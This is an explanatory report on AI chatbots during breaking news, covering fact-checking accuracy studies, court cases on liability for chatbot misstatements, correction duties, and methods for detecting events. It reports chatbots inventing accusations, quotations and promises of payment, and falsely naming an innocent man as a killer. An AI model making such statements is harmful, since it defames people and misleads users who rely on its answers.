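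He had reason for caution. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the shorter war between Israel and Iran the year before and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts.

From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about viral claims just before publishing its own findings, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok misidentified a video of a fire beside Glasgow's main railway station as footage of an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT attributed the same video to a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv and named the street.

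Some models corrected their answers after Full Fact published its articles, often citing them. Others repeated the error or made a new one. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary app, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the test used outdated models, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims. These are fair points about what typical users see. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had published its corrections and contacted the company, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered when the claims were new. Full Fact's figure also counts only errors, so it isn't an error rate.

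Grok's better answers about the Iran war often depended on existing work by fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok sometimes missed manipulated material, but in other cases it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 political claims, in which curated evidence helped the models most. Such evidence does not yet exist in the first hour of an attack.

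### How Grok performs as a fact-checker

Indicator reports that "Is this true?" was the most common message people sent to Grok in its first six months on X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.7 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The two bots agreed on 53% of the posts they both rated, and on 14% one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

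Renault and colleagues also hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts. In an early version of the study, with 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with a professional 54.5% of the time, clearly less often than the professionals agreed with each other (64.0%). In the latest version, with 188 posts, the gap almost disappeared, with Grok-3 at 57.9% and the professionals at 59.3%. The larger sample may explain part of the change. The version of Grok may matter too, since in the early study, versions reached through the developer interface did better than the public bot.

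Matching the professionals' rate of agreement is an achievement, but it doesn't mean Grok is right 58% of the time or as reliable as a professional. The agreement rate counts all disagreements equally, however serious they are. Two fact-checkers may differ only over whether a claim is false or misleading, while a bot that disagrees with them just as often could be making much cruder mistakes, such as naming an innocent man as a killer.

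*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined how people use the bot. It covered 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, of which 17.8% were requests to verify something. It did not measure accuracy. Grok typically answered in under three minutes, and its median reply had 44 views, which suggests that most of its mistakes reach few people. But the median doesn't show how widely the most-viewed replies spread, and a few false accusations can make someone's life miserable.

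Bobek and colleagues also compared Grok with Community Notes, X's system for letting users attach corrections to posts. In 85.7% of cases where a post eventually received a note that other users rated helpful, someone had asked Grok about the post before the note appeared. These notes typically appeared 21 hours after the post. The typical request for verification came sooner, at six hours, but most of the exchanges in this study still took place after the first hour.

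*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined requests to Grok from January and February 2026. By then, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Among 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on 2.1%. It named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers. In most of the rest, it referred vaguely to reports or searches.

To check Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren gave a Perplexity model several hundred of the same posts. Where that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This suggests that most of the verdicts were sound, though two systems that search the same web can make the same error. Perplexity probably also had access to later reporting.

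### The first hour and the next day

The case for these bots is stronger than their famous failures suggest. A person who doubts a post can get an answer within a minute, and it is usually better than a guess. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true about half the time, and X never displays Community Notes that confirm a true post. Only 3.3% of the posts users asked about had a displayed note of any kind. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

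A chatbot's persuasiveness is also a danger when it is wrong. Penn State researcher S. Shyam Sundar told CBS News that people tend to see AI as less biased than a stranger online. A chatbot's false answer about a suspect can therefore be more convincing than the anonymous post that started the rumour.

Questions about a day-old BBC story are also much easier to answer than questions about an attack in its first hour. Reporters and editors have already checked the story, and the answer to every test question has been published. Other outlets have usually repeated the facts, which helps the three of the six chatbots that almost never cited the BBC and must have found their answers elsewhere. In the first hour of an attack, reliable pages may not exist yet, the reported numbers change, and false posts can outnumber true ones.

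A chatbot's average accuracy can almost completely hide poor performance on breaking news. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about the news, and 20 of them concern an attack that has just happened. If it gets half of those 20 wrong but is right 95% of the time on the rest, it makes 10 + 49 = 59 errors, for an overall accuracy of 94.1%. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would see a drop of less than one point, even if the chatbot had accused an innocent person of murder in some of those ten wrong answers.

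Indicator similarly advises against trusting Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving news or images of conflict, while accepting that its verdicts may be "more right than wrong at scale". The available studies support both points, but the evidence against trusting Grok in the first hour after an event comes mainly from individual failures. None of the studies measured accuracy separately for that hour.

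In that hour, a chatbot should often abstain, and Grok rarely does. Wack and Warren's 2.1% included both plain evasions and answers in which Grok said it could not verify the claim. Some noncommittal replies may also be among the 20% that an AI model classed as mixed. But the model used that label more often than the human checkers did, so even the combined 22% probably overestimates how often Grok held back.

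Abstaining also has a drawback, because it is less useful than a correct answer. In September 2026, an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated online. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, while Microsoft's Copilot replied that there was too little evidence to judge, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Copilot's answer was better than Grok's but less useful than those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which correctly rejected the picture.

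## False statements by company chatbots and who is liable

An airline's chatbot can answer questions about refunds from rules the airline wrote, which is easier than piecing together what happened in an attack from whatever information is available. If the chatbot still gets the rules wrong, the customer can lose money, and a court may have to decide who bears the loss. The best-known ruling on this comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

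### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about its bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where the policy excluded claims made after travel.

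Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee put the reduced fare at about $380 each way, in Canadian dollars. There is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back, then applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed, and in February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

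Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule on the linked page. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but didn't produce them. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which means causing someone a loss by carelessly giving them false or misleading information. A claimant must prove five elements, each on the balance of probabilities.

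Rivers found that the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer created a duty of care. The chatbot's statement was easy to prove inaccurate because it contradicted the airline's own page.

On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had supplied no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and had not explained why the page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot or why customers should check one part of its website against another. For the same reason, Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot's answer. The prompt refund application was also consistent with Moffatt's claim to have relied on it.

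Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, and awarded damages equal to the difference between the price paid and the bereavement price. Moffatt had claimed $880 by treating $380 as the whole cost of each flight. Rivers added taxes and fees to the $380 and arrived at $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. Rivers seems to have made two arithmetic errors. The tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not $1,630.36, and the reduced fares with taxes and fees come to $969.48, not $979.48. Under Rivers's method, Moffatt should have received another $20.

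Rivers took the airline's argument about agents to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He said that a chatbot is part of the website, and that a company is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada may not have meant this, because the words "separate legal entity" are the tribunal's. But comparing the chatbot to an employee still supported Moffatt's case, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their employees tell customers at work.

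### How far the ruling reaches

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada binds no other court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told a mailing list of legal academics that it was a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially", though he expected many similar cases. Lawyers elsewhere still treat it as a guide. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts may well reason the same way, but no reported case there has decided the question.

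The principle is also older than chatbots. Sookman, a Canadian lawyer who wrote a textbook on computer law, cites a 1972 American case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. He regrets that Rivers had so little information on negligence. Air Canada might have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that it hadn't been careless, even though the answer was wrong. It apparently didn't rely on any disclaimer in its website's terms either.

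Sookman later added a report that Air Canada's chatbot did not use AI. If that is correct, the finding of negligence may not apply as directly to language models. Someone at Air Canada would have written the wrong answer in advance, and anyone who compared it with the policy could have caught it. A language model's answers vary, so no one can check them all against the policy in advance.

### A storm and a temporary waiver

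The Air Canada case involved a stable policy and no public event. In a crisis, however, a company may change its rules within hours while its chatbot keeps repeating the old ones.

A hypothetical airline gives no refunds on its cheapest tickets. At 10 a.m. on Monday, as a storm approaches, it announces that anyone booked to fly on Monday or Tuesday may cancel for a full refund until further notice. At 8 p.m., with the storm weakening, it ends this waiver. Its chatbot answers from a copy of the rules that updates once a day, at 6 p.m.

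At noon on Monday, a woman with a $400 ticket for Tuesday asks the airline's chatbot whether she can get a refund. It answers that her fare is non-refundable, so she keeps the ticket. Her flight leaves on time, but floods have closed the road to the airport. If 60 passengers an hour ask the same question, the chatbot wrongly refuses 480 of them by 6 p.m.

After the refresh, the chatbot's answers are correct for two hours. Then the waiver ends, and for the next 22 hours it offers refunds that the airline no longer gives. On Tuesday morning, a man booked on an evening flight accepts the offer and cancels his $400 ticket, but the airline refuses to refund him.

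The man's claim closely resembles Moffatt's, since he acted on a promise of money that the company then refused to pay. The woman's claim is harder to make because she has to show that she would have cancelled on Monday, and she may never learn that the waiver existed. An airline is therefore more likely to hear about refunds its chatbot wrongly promised than about those it wrongly refused, even if both errors cost customers the same amount.

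Both passengers would also have to prove negligence. The airline can't claim the change surprised it, because it made the change itself. A tribunal might forgive a ten-minute delay in updating the chatbot, but an eight-hour delay would be hard to defend when staff could have switched off its refund answers. The airline's best defence against the woman would be a prominent storm notice on its website, dated that morning. Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another, but a fresh notice would give a customer some reason to doubt the chatbot.

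### A German clinic and a Chinese promise

The closest successor to Moffatt's case involves Aesthetify, a German cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on its website said both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training. It also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on every point, and the association has published the judgment. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could trace why it gave a particular answer. The judges replied that the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and set its limits, and had proved that it controlled the chatbot by fixing the fault once the association complained.

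The clinic said the outside firm that built the chatbot had trained it only on accurate text. This defence failed because the clinic was responsible for its contractor and should have expected patients to ask about qualifications. The clinic also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The judges thought many people trust a machine more than a person, and doubted that the clinic would have installed a chatbot it expected customers to disbelieve.

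DLA Piper (2026) sees the case as a sign that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as fixed content. The ruling was not final in June 2026, and the clinic had permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

A Chinese developer won a case over its chatbot's promise to pay a user. The user had asked about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI cannot make a binding promise because it "lacks the capacity for civil rights," as quoted in City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000. Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. Neither side appealed the January 2026 ruling, which is now final.

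Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but Air Canada lost its case and the Hangzhou developer won. Air Canada had deployed its chatbot to provide information about the airline's own refunds. The Hangzhou chatbot's statements were about a university its developer didn't run, and the developer had never decided to offer compensation. A shop that lets an agent quote prices and close sales is closer to Air Canada, so it probably couldn't get out of a bad deal by citing the Hangzhou ruling.

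### Defamation by chatbot

The false statement harmed Moffatt, the person who received it. In defamation, a false statement made to one person damages the reputation of another, who may not know the conversation took place.

On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted in German that Campact, a campaigning association, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. In September, Hamburg's regional court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI had the chance to show the claim was true but offered nothing to support it. The judges held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. They also thought users would give Grok's posts extra weight because Grok describes them as based on facts. The order is provisional, and the published copy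 doesn't record whether it became final.

Google's AI Overviews made a worse mistake when someone searched for a Munich publishing house's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview answered yes and described the alleged tricks. It had apparently mixed up the publisher with other firms, and none of the linked pages connected them. In LG München I (2026), the judges therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement and issued an injunction on 28 May 2026. That ruling is provisional too, and Google is challenging it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

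American plaintiffs have had less success so far. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and ChatGPT falsely wrote that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have believed the summary, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI's lawyers, Gibson Dunn, say the judge accepted that the company was not even negligent, because it works hard to reduce such errors and warns users about them.

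The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, saying its AI had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. No court ruled on his claim. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, according to The Verge's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

Robert Starbuck's suit against Google lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented conviction for a shooting. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, so both sides must now exchange evidence (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). At this stage she had to take Starbuck's allegations as true. One of them is that 2,843,917 people received falsehoods about him. That figure came from Google's AI, and the judge let it stand only because it was possible.

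As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that those responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. He says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have expected the error about him.

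James Keene, whose life story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, makes a similar complaint in Illinois. He alleges, but has not yet proved, that AI Overviews contained false statements about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, and that falsehoods kept appearing long after he told Google they were wrong. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

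The German claimants wanted an order to stop the statements, which the courts could grant without finding anyone at fault, whereas Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault to get them. These results therefore don't show that German judges trust chatbots less than American judges do.

### Whether the deployer should always answer

The case for always holding the deployer liable rests on four premises. The deployer chose to let software speak in its name and benefits from doing so. It has more control over what the software says than the public does. Readers can't be expected to know which of the software's statements to trust. And if the deployer isn't liable, an injured person will often have nobody else to seek compensation from.

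It is hard to dispute that a company chooses to deploy its chatbot. Air Canada could have closed its chatbot and kept the web page. The Munich judges also gave weight to the lack of anyone else to sue, noting that the publisher had no claim against the linked websites because they had never made the accusation. A chatbot has no money to pay damages. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Delaware officials proposed a legal form in July 2026 that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. A claimant could presumably sue such a firm, but it might own very little.

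Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google argued in Keene's case that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, given the warnings attached to them. In a court filing quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had compared OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The Munich judges added that an overview would lose much of its use if readers had to check every link.

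A warning that answers may be wrong is reasonable on a general-purpose chatbot, especially when users can check the answer against the original document, as a journalist summarizing a complaint should. It is a poor excuse when an airline's chatbot misstates the refund rules, because the airline knows its own rules and a customer who has to look them up elsewhere gains nothing by asking the chatbot.

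User manipulation challenges the premise that companies control what their chatbots say. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google says Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce the false statements, an argument his lawyer calls "victim blaming". The judges in Hamm expressly left open whether a deployer is liable for errors that leading questions provoke.

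Someone who tricks a chatbot into promising a free flight has not relied on the promise and should get nothing. But the trick should not bar a claim by someone else it harms, at least when the chatbot publishes its replies. In August 2026, for example, users got Grok to accuse Elon Musk of a crime. Those users were not deceived, but anyone else on X could read the posts.

A small business that deploys a chatbot has a fairer complaint about the model's supplier. A florist who uses Meta's Business Agent can supply a price list but cannot fix the language model. Sookman expects future cases to examine who is responsible among the many companies involved. But the florist's customer has no contract with the supplier and cannot find out which company caused the error, so it makes more sense for the florist to compensate the customer and recover the money from the supplier. The florist can recover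 it only if the supplier's terms allow it, and a florist has little power to negotiate those terms with Meta. Lawmakers could address this by preventing suppliers from excluding all liability to small businesses.

Making companies pay damages for every chatbot error would go too far. A hotel's chatbot might accurately pass on a police statement that a road is open, and the police might then correct it. The hotel should correct its answer too, but it was not careless. If it had to pay anyway, it would have good reason to refuse every question about roads during a storm. According to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, Chinese courts ask what the provider did to prevent errors, which allows for honest mistakes of this kind. A company deserves much less leeway when its chatbot makes false statements about its own prices and refunds. New York City has proposed a rule that goes further in one respect,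 because relying on technology would be no defence.

### What correction is owed

Updating Air Canada's chatbot would have protected later customers but would not have helped Moffatt, who had already received a false answer. Someone in that position needs the correct answer in time to act on it, and may also need compensation.

In the storm example, the airline has to reach the 480 passengers whom its chatbot wrongly refused. Its chat logs should show who asked, and it has contact details for everyone with a booking. If it discovers the error at 7 p.m., an hour before the waiver ends, it should give those passengers longer to cancel. It should also pay people who cancelled because the chatbot offered them a refund. Rivers's decision doesn't oblige a company to look for other misled customers, since he was deciding only one claim, but few of them will come forward if they don't know the answer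 was wrong.

Aesthetify switched off its chatbot as soon as the consumer association complained. It then had it reprogrammed to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to remove the word from its answers. Aesthetify still lost in court because German law normally requires a company to promise to pay a penalty if it repeats the statement, and it had refused. The fix was also crude, since Aesthetify's website had advertised that some of its other doctors were specialists, and the chatbot presumably can no longer mention this.

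Google's eventual correction in Munich was more precise, because later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The publisher complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026, and Google directed it to an online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A delay of three weeks is too long for a person whom a chatbot has falsely named as a killer.

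Deployers have another reason to act on complaints under American law. As the Delaware judge noted, courts can treat a refusal to retract a false statement as evidence of actual malice. A company that ignores a well-founded complaint may therefore find it much harder to defend the next false statement about the same person.

A false public post needs a public correction, in the same thread and at least as visible as the original. Grok's post about Campact was still online almost seven weeks after it appeared, when the Hamburg court ruled. Deleting a false post protects new readers but leaves earlier ones misinformed. The correction should not open with the accusation. After Grok wrongly named Michael Mallinson as Charlie Kirk's killer, a good correction would have begun by saying that Mallinson was in Toronto during the shooting.

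## Recognising that context has become unstable

An airline that ends a refund waiver knows exactly when its chatbot's answers go out of date, but it gets no such notice when another airline's plane crashes or a joke about flying turns nasty.

### Signals that something has changed

The most familiar sign that context has become unstable is a sudden burst of posts on one subject. Software can detect a burst within minutes without understanding the subject, but the burst alone doesn't show why people are posting. Celeb Boutique noticed the surge of posts about Aurora and mistook it for interest in a dress.

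Many weather and emergency agencies publish warnings that name the hazard in a format software can read, so an agent can register a flood without interpreting anyone's posts. But agencies only issue alerts about the hazards they are responsible for, so an agent relying on them would have missed an event like the death of the musician Prince.

Reports that contradict each other, or that editors keep revising, suggest that the facts are unsettled. *C-Unseen* (2026) looks for early signs of change by comparing successive snapshots of a body of text and finding facts that conflict with the rest and reappear later. Under the strictest matching rule, it found an average of 4.2 of five known signals, while the best competing method found 1.4. Five signals make a very small test, and waiting for a fact to reappear delays detection further. Agreement between reports can also mislead, since every copy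 of the rumour about Michael Mallinson named the same man.

The questions users ask can also change suddenly. *From Events to Trending* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, looks for these changes in a large chatbot service. Only about 0.5% of questions concern current events, and people word them so differently that a surge is hard to see in the logs. The system therefore collects events from news sites, uses a language model to write questions people might ask about each one, and compares incoming questions with those.

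In a live test, 93% of the questions the system flagged were about a current event, up from 72% for a simpler version. It flagged 0.51% of all traffic, so it probably missed few such questions, if the estimate that they make up 0.5% of traffic is right. But it can't recognise a question about an event that no news site has reported yet.

When someone dies, almost everything written about them changes meaning at once, including a birthday greeting, an old joke or a quotation. Software can look for the person's name beside words such as "died", although hoaxes use the same words. Waiting for two news organizations to confirm the death independently would filter out most hoaxes but delay detection by some minutes. A deployer needs to monitor only the people named in its queue or its chatbot's documents.

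### Detecting a burst, step by step

The simplest test compares a word's current count with its usual level. If a stream contains 10,000 posts an hour and one post in 1,000 usually includes the word "crash", the expected count is 10 an hour. The standard deviation, which measures ordinary variation, is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2, so an hour with 20 such posts is about three standard deviations above normal. *Cross Event Detection and Topic Evolution Mining in cross events* (2026) builds on this kind of test and gives more weight to phrases that many different people use, so one very busy account is less likely to be mistaken for an event.

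Chance alone would produce a count of 20 or more about once in 300 hours, so a system that watched 1,000 such words would get about three false bursts every hour. Counting by fixed hours also delays detection. If a plane crashes at 2:55, the count at 3:00 includes only five minutes of posts about it.

Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, looked at the gaps between messages instead. He was a computer scientist who wanted a better way to organize his own email. In the simplest version of his model, a stream is always in one of two states, quiet or burst, and each state has its own average rate of messages. The method finds the sequence of states that explains the observed gaps at the lowest total cost. In a state with an average of *α* messages a minute, a gap of *x* minutes costs

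*αx* − ln *α*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every switch between states costs ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*), where *p* is the assumed chance of a switch before any given message.

Suppose an airline normally receives a message containing "crash" every 10 minutes (*α* = 0.1), and one every 2 minutes during a burst (*α* = 0.5). If *p* is 0.01, the penalty for a switch is ln 99, or 4.60.

1. A gap of 10 minutes costs 3.30 in the quiet state and 5.69 in the burst state, so the stream stays quiet.
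2. A gap of one minute costs 2.40 in the quiet state and 1.19 in the burst state, a saving of 1.21.
3. Three one-minute gaps in a row save 3.63, which is less than the cost of switching, so the stream still counts as quiet.
4. A fourth one-minute gap raises the saving to 4.84. Switching is now cheaper, and the alarm goes off four minutes after the run of messages began.

The penalty for switching states keeps the method from reacting to every small flurry of messages. Kleinberg warned that simpler ways of analysing gaps find many short, spurious bursts and split long bursts. But later messages can overturn the result. If the next gap lasts 10 minutes, the best explanation of the whole sequence under the method is that the stream was quiet throughout. This revision does no harm when analysing an email archive, but a live system would already have raised its alarm.

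### How fast and accurate detectors are

Much of the recent research measures accuracy but not speed. *Effective and Unsupervised Social Event Detection and Evolution* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to group tweets by event. On English tweets from 2012, the groupings scored between 0.55 and 0.97 depending on the day, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct groups. The system beat earlier methods on nearly every day, although an older method sometimes did better on French tweets from 2018. The system processes tweets one day at a time, so these scores don't show how quickly it would recognise an event.

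*Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (Shala, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) tested how early a system could detect a firestorm, a sudden wave of outrage against a person or organization. The system reads a growing Reddit thread, five more comments at a time. A language model estimates the share of negative comments, how far the argument has escalated and how many people are fuelling it. The system gave a warning in 59 of 60 firestorms, after an average of 8.56 comments. It also gave false alarms in 13 of 60 calm threads (22%).

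The real rate could well be higher. Of the 100 calm threads in the full collection, 85 came from science forums, which supplied none of the firestorms. A furious political thread is easier to tell from a question about physics than from an ordinary political argument. One person labelled all the threads. The warning also depends on angry comments, so if the agent's own post caused the anger, the warning comes only after that post is public. Even so, a warning after nine comments would have helped *The New Yorker*, whose cartoon stayed up for about two hours.

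*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes a system that picked out newsworthy items for a reporter. A typical run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents. Jeremy Stahl of *Slate* noticed the Boston bombing about as quickly, but software can do this all night. However, the system's ratings were poor. In a sample of just 20, only half of the items it rated highly deserved that rating in the reporter's view, and it missed half of the items that did.

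*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measures speed and accuracy together as the share of time during which the decision in force is correct. One of its examples is a call recorder that should stop while a customer reads out card details. The best system had the right decision in force only about two-thirds of the time. Slower, more accurate models had outdated answers in force 42% to 47% of the time, while a fast model had wrong ones in force 35% of the time.

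Those tests updated decisions every 0.5 to 8 seconds, so a few seconds of computing mattered far more than they would for an agent watching for disasters. The measure would still suit such an agent, because a detector that is always right but three hours late leaves the agent running under the wrong rules in the meantime.

Some changes are too gradual to produce a burst. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot began to rise in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have detected the rise by October, six months before the issue reached wider public debate. That five-month lag would be too long in a disaster, but it is acceptable for detecting that a word is slowly becoming an insult.

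### Google's definition of a sensitive event

A detector also needs a definition of what it should detect. Google's advertising policy *Inappropriate content* defines a sensitive event as "an unforeseen event or development that creates significant risk to Google's ability" to provide reliable information and to limit insensitive or exploitative material in prominent or paid features. Its examples are events with significant social, cultural or political impact, such as natural disasters, public health emergencies, terrorism, conflict and mass violence. Google introduced the definition in *Update to Inappropriate content policy (February 2024)* (2024). It is useful because it covers both unsettled facts and a changed public mood.

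A celebrity's death is a doubtful case. Google's *Updates to Inappropriate content Policy (March 2020)* (2020) listed "death" among tragic events, but the current examples don't include it. Prince's death clearly had a significant cultural impact. The death of a singer with 5,000 devoted fans wouldn't, but her record label would still need to stop its cheerful posts about her tour immediately. "Unforeseen" also poorly describes the death of a 97-year-old actor after weeks in hospital.

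The word "unforeseen" is harder to apply to election night, because everyone knows the date. A disputed count might qualify as an unforeseen "development", but by then an agent may already have announced a winner. A burst detector doesn't help much either, because people post heavily about every election. Disagreement among news organizations about the winner, or a withdrawn projection, is a better signal. The deployer can also mark the whole night as unstable on its calendar in advance.

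For a foreign disaster, the definition doesn't specify whose society or culture must be affected. The attack in Mogadishu in April 2013 mattered greatly to Somalis, but American companies largely didn't notice it. Overall counts can hide such an event. Suppose a company receives 1,000 messages an hour, 20 of them from Somalia, and the Somali messages double to 40. The total rises by 2%, which is well within ordinary variation, but the Somali count is more than four standard deviations above normal. A company with customers in many countries should count messages by country or language.

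The definition of a sensitive event fits worst when a meme stops being funny because of later news. For example, a video of a man stumbling off a stage might become a popular joke, and three days later his family might announce that he has died of a brain tumour. A restaurant might already have scheduled its own version for that evening. One private death is unlikely to count as a sensitive event under the current wording, though the 2020 wording would have covered it. The number of posts may not rise, since people were already sharing the video widely, but the words around it change from "hilarious" to "his poor family".

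A deployer that borrows Google's definition should drop "unforeseen", restore "death" to the list, and judge the impact on its own audience.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if unstable hours are rare. Suppose 1 hour in 200 is unstable, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of unstable hours and 2% of stable ones. In 20,000 hours, a little over two years, there are 100 unstable hours, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 19,900 hours produce 398 false alarms. Only 95 of the 493 alarms, about 19%, are real.

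That is about four alarms a week, of which fewer than one is real, so staff may soon stop reading them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.5%. False alarms are a much bigger problem for the firestorm detector. If 1 thread in 100 were a firestorm, only about 4% of its warnings would be real at the rates Shala and colleagues measured.

Requiring two signals before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If the errors of two detectors of this quality were independent, about 92% of alarms would be real, and the pair would still catch 90% of unstable hours. In practice the errors would overlap, since an event such as a football final increases both posts and questions. The alarm would also have to wait for the slower signal.

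If each event lasts 20 hours, a detector can miss the first hour of every event and still catch 95% of unstable hours. Mistakes are most likely in that first hour, so a deployer should also check how soon the detector flags each event.

With about four false alarms for every real emergency, the first response should do little harm and be easy to reverse. It is justified only if the harm it prevents in a real emergency is more than about four times the harm it does in a false alarm. Pausing a queue of jokes for an hour easily meets that standard. Deleting the queue or closing the account may not, so stronger measures should usually wait for confirmation.

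### The No Kings takedown

Meta's response to a surge in October 2026 was disruptive and not fully reversible. On 17 October, No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, held thousands of events across the United States to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta's automated systems took the movement's Instagram account offline. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that the organizers could not post again until after 5 p.m.

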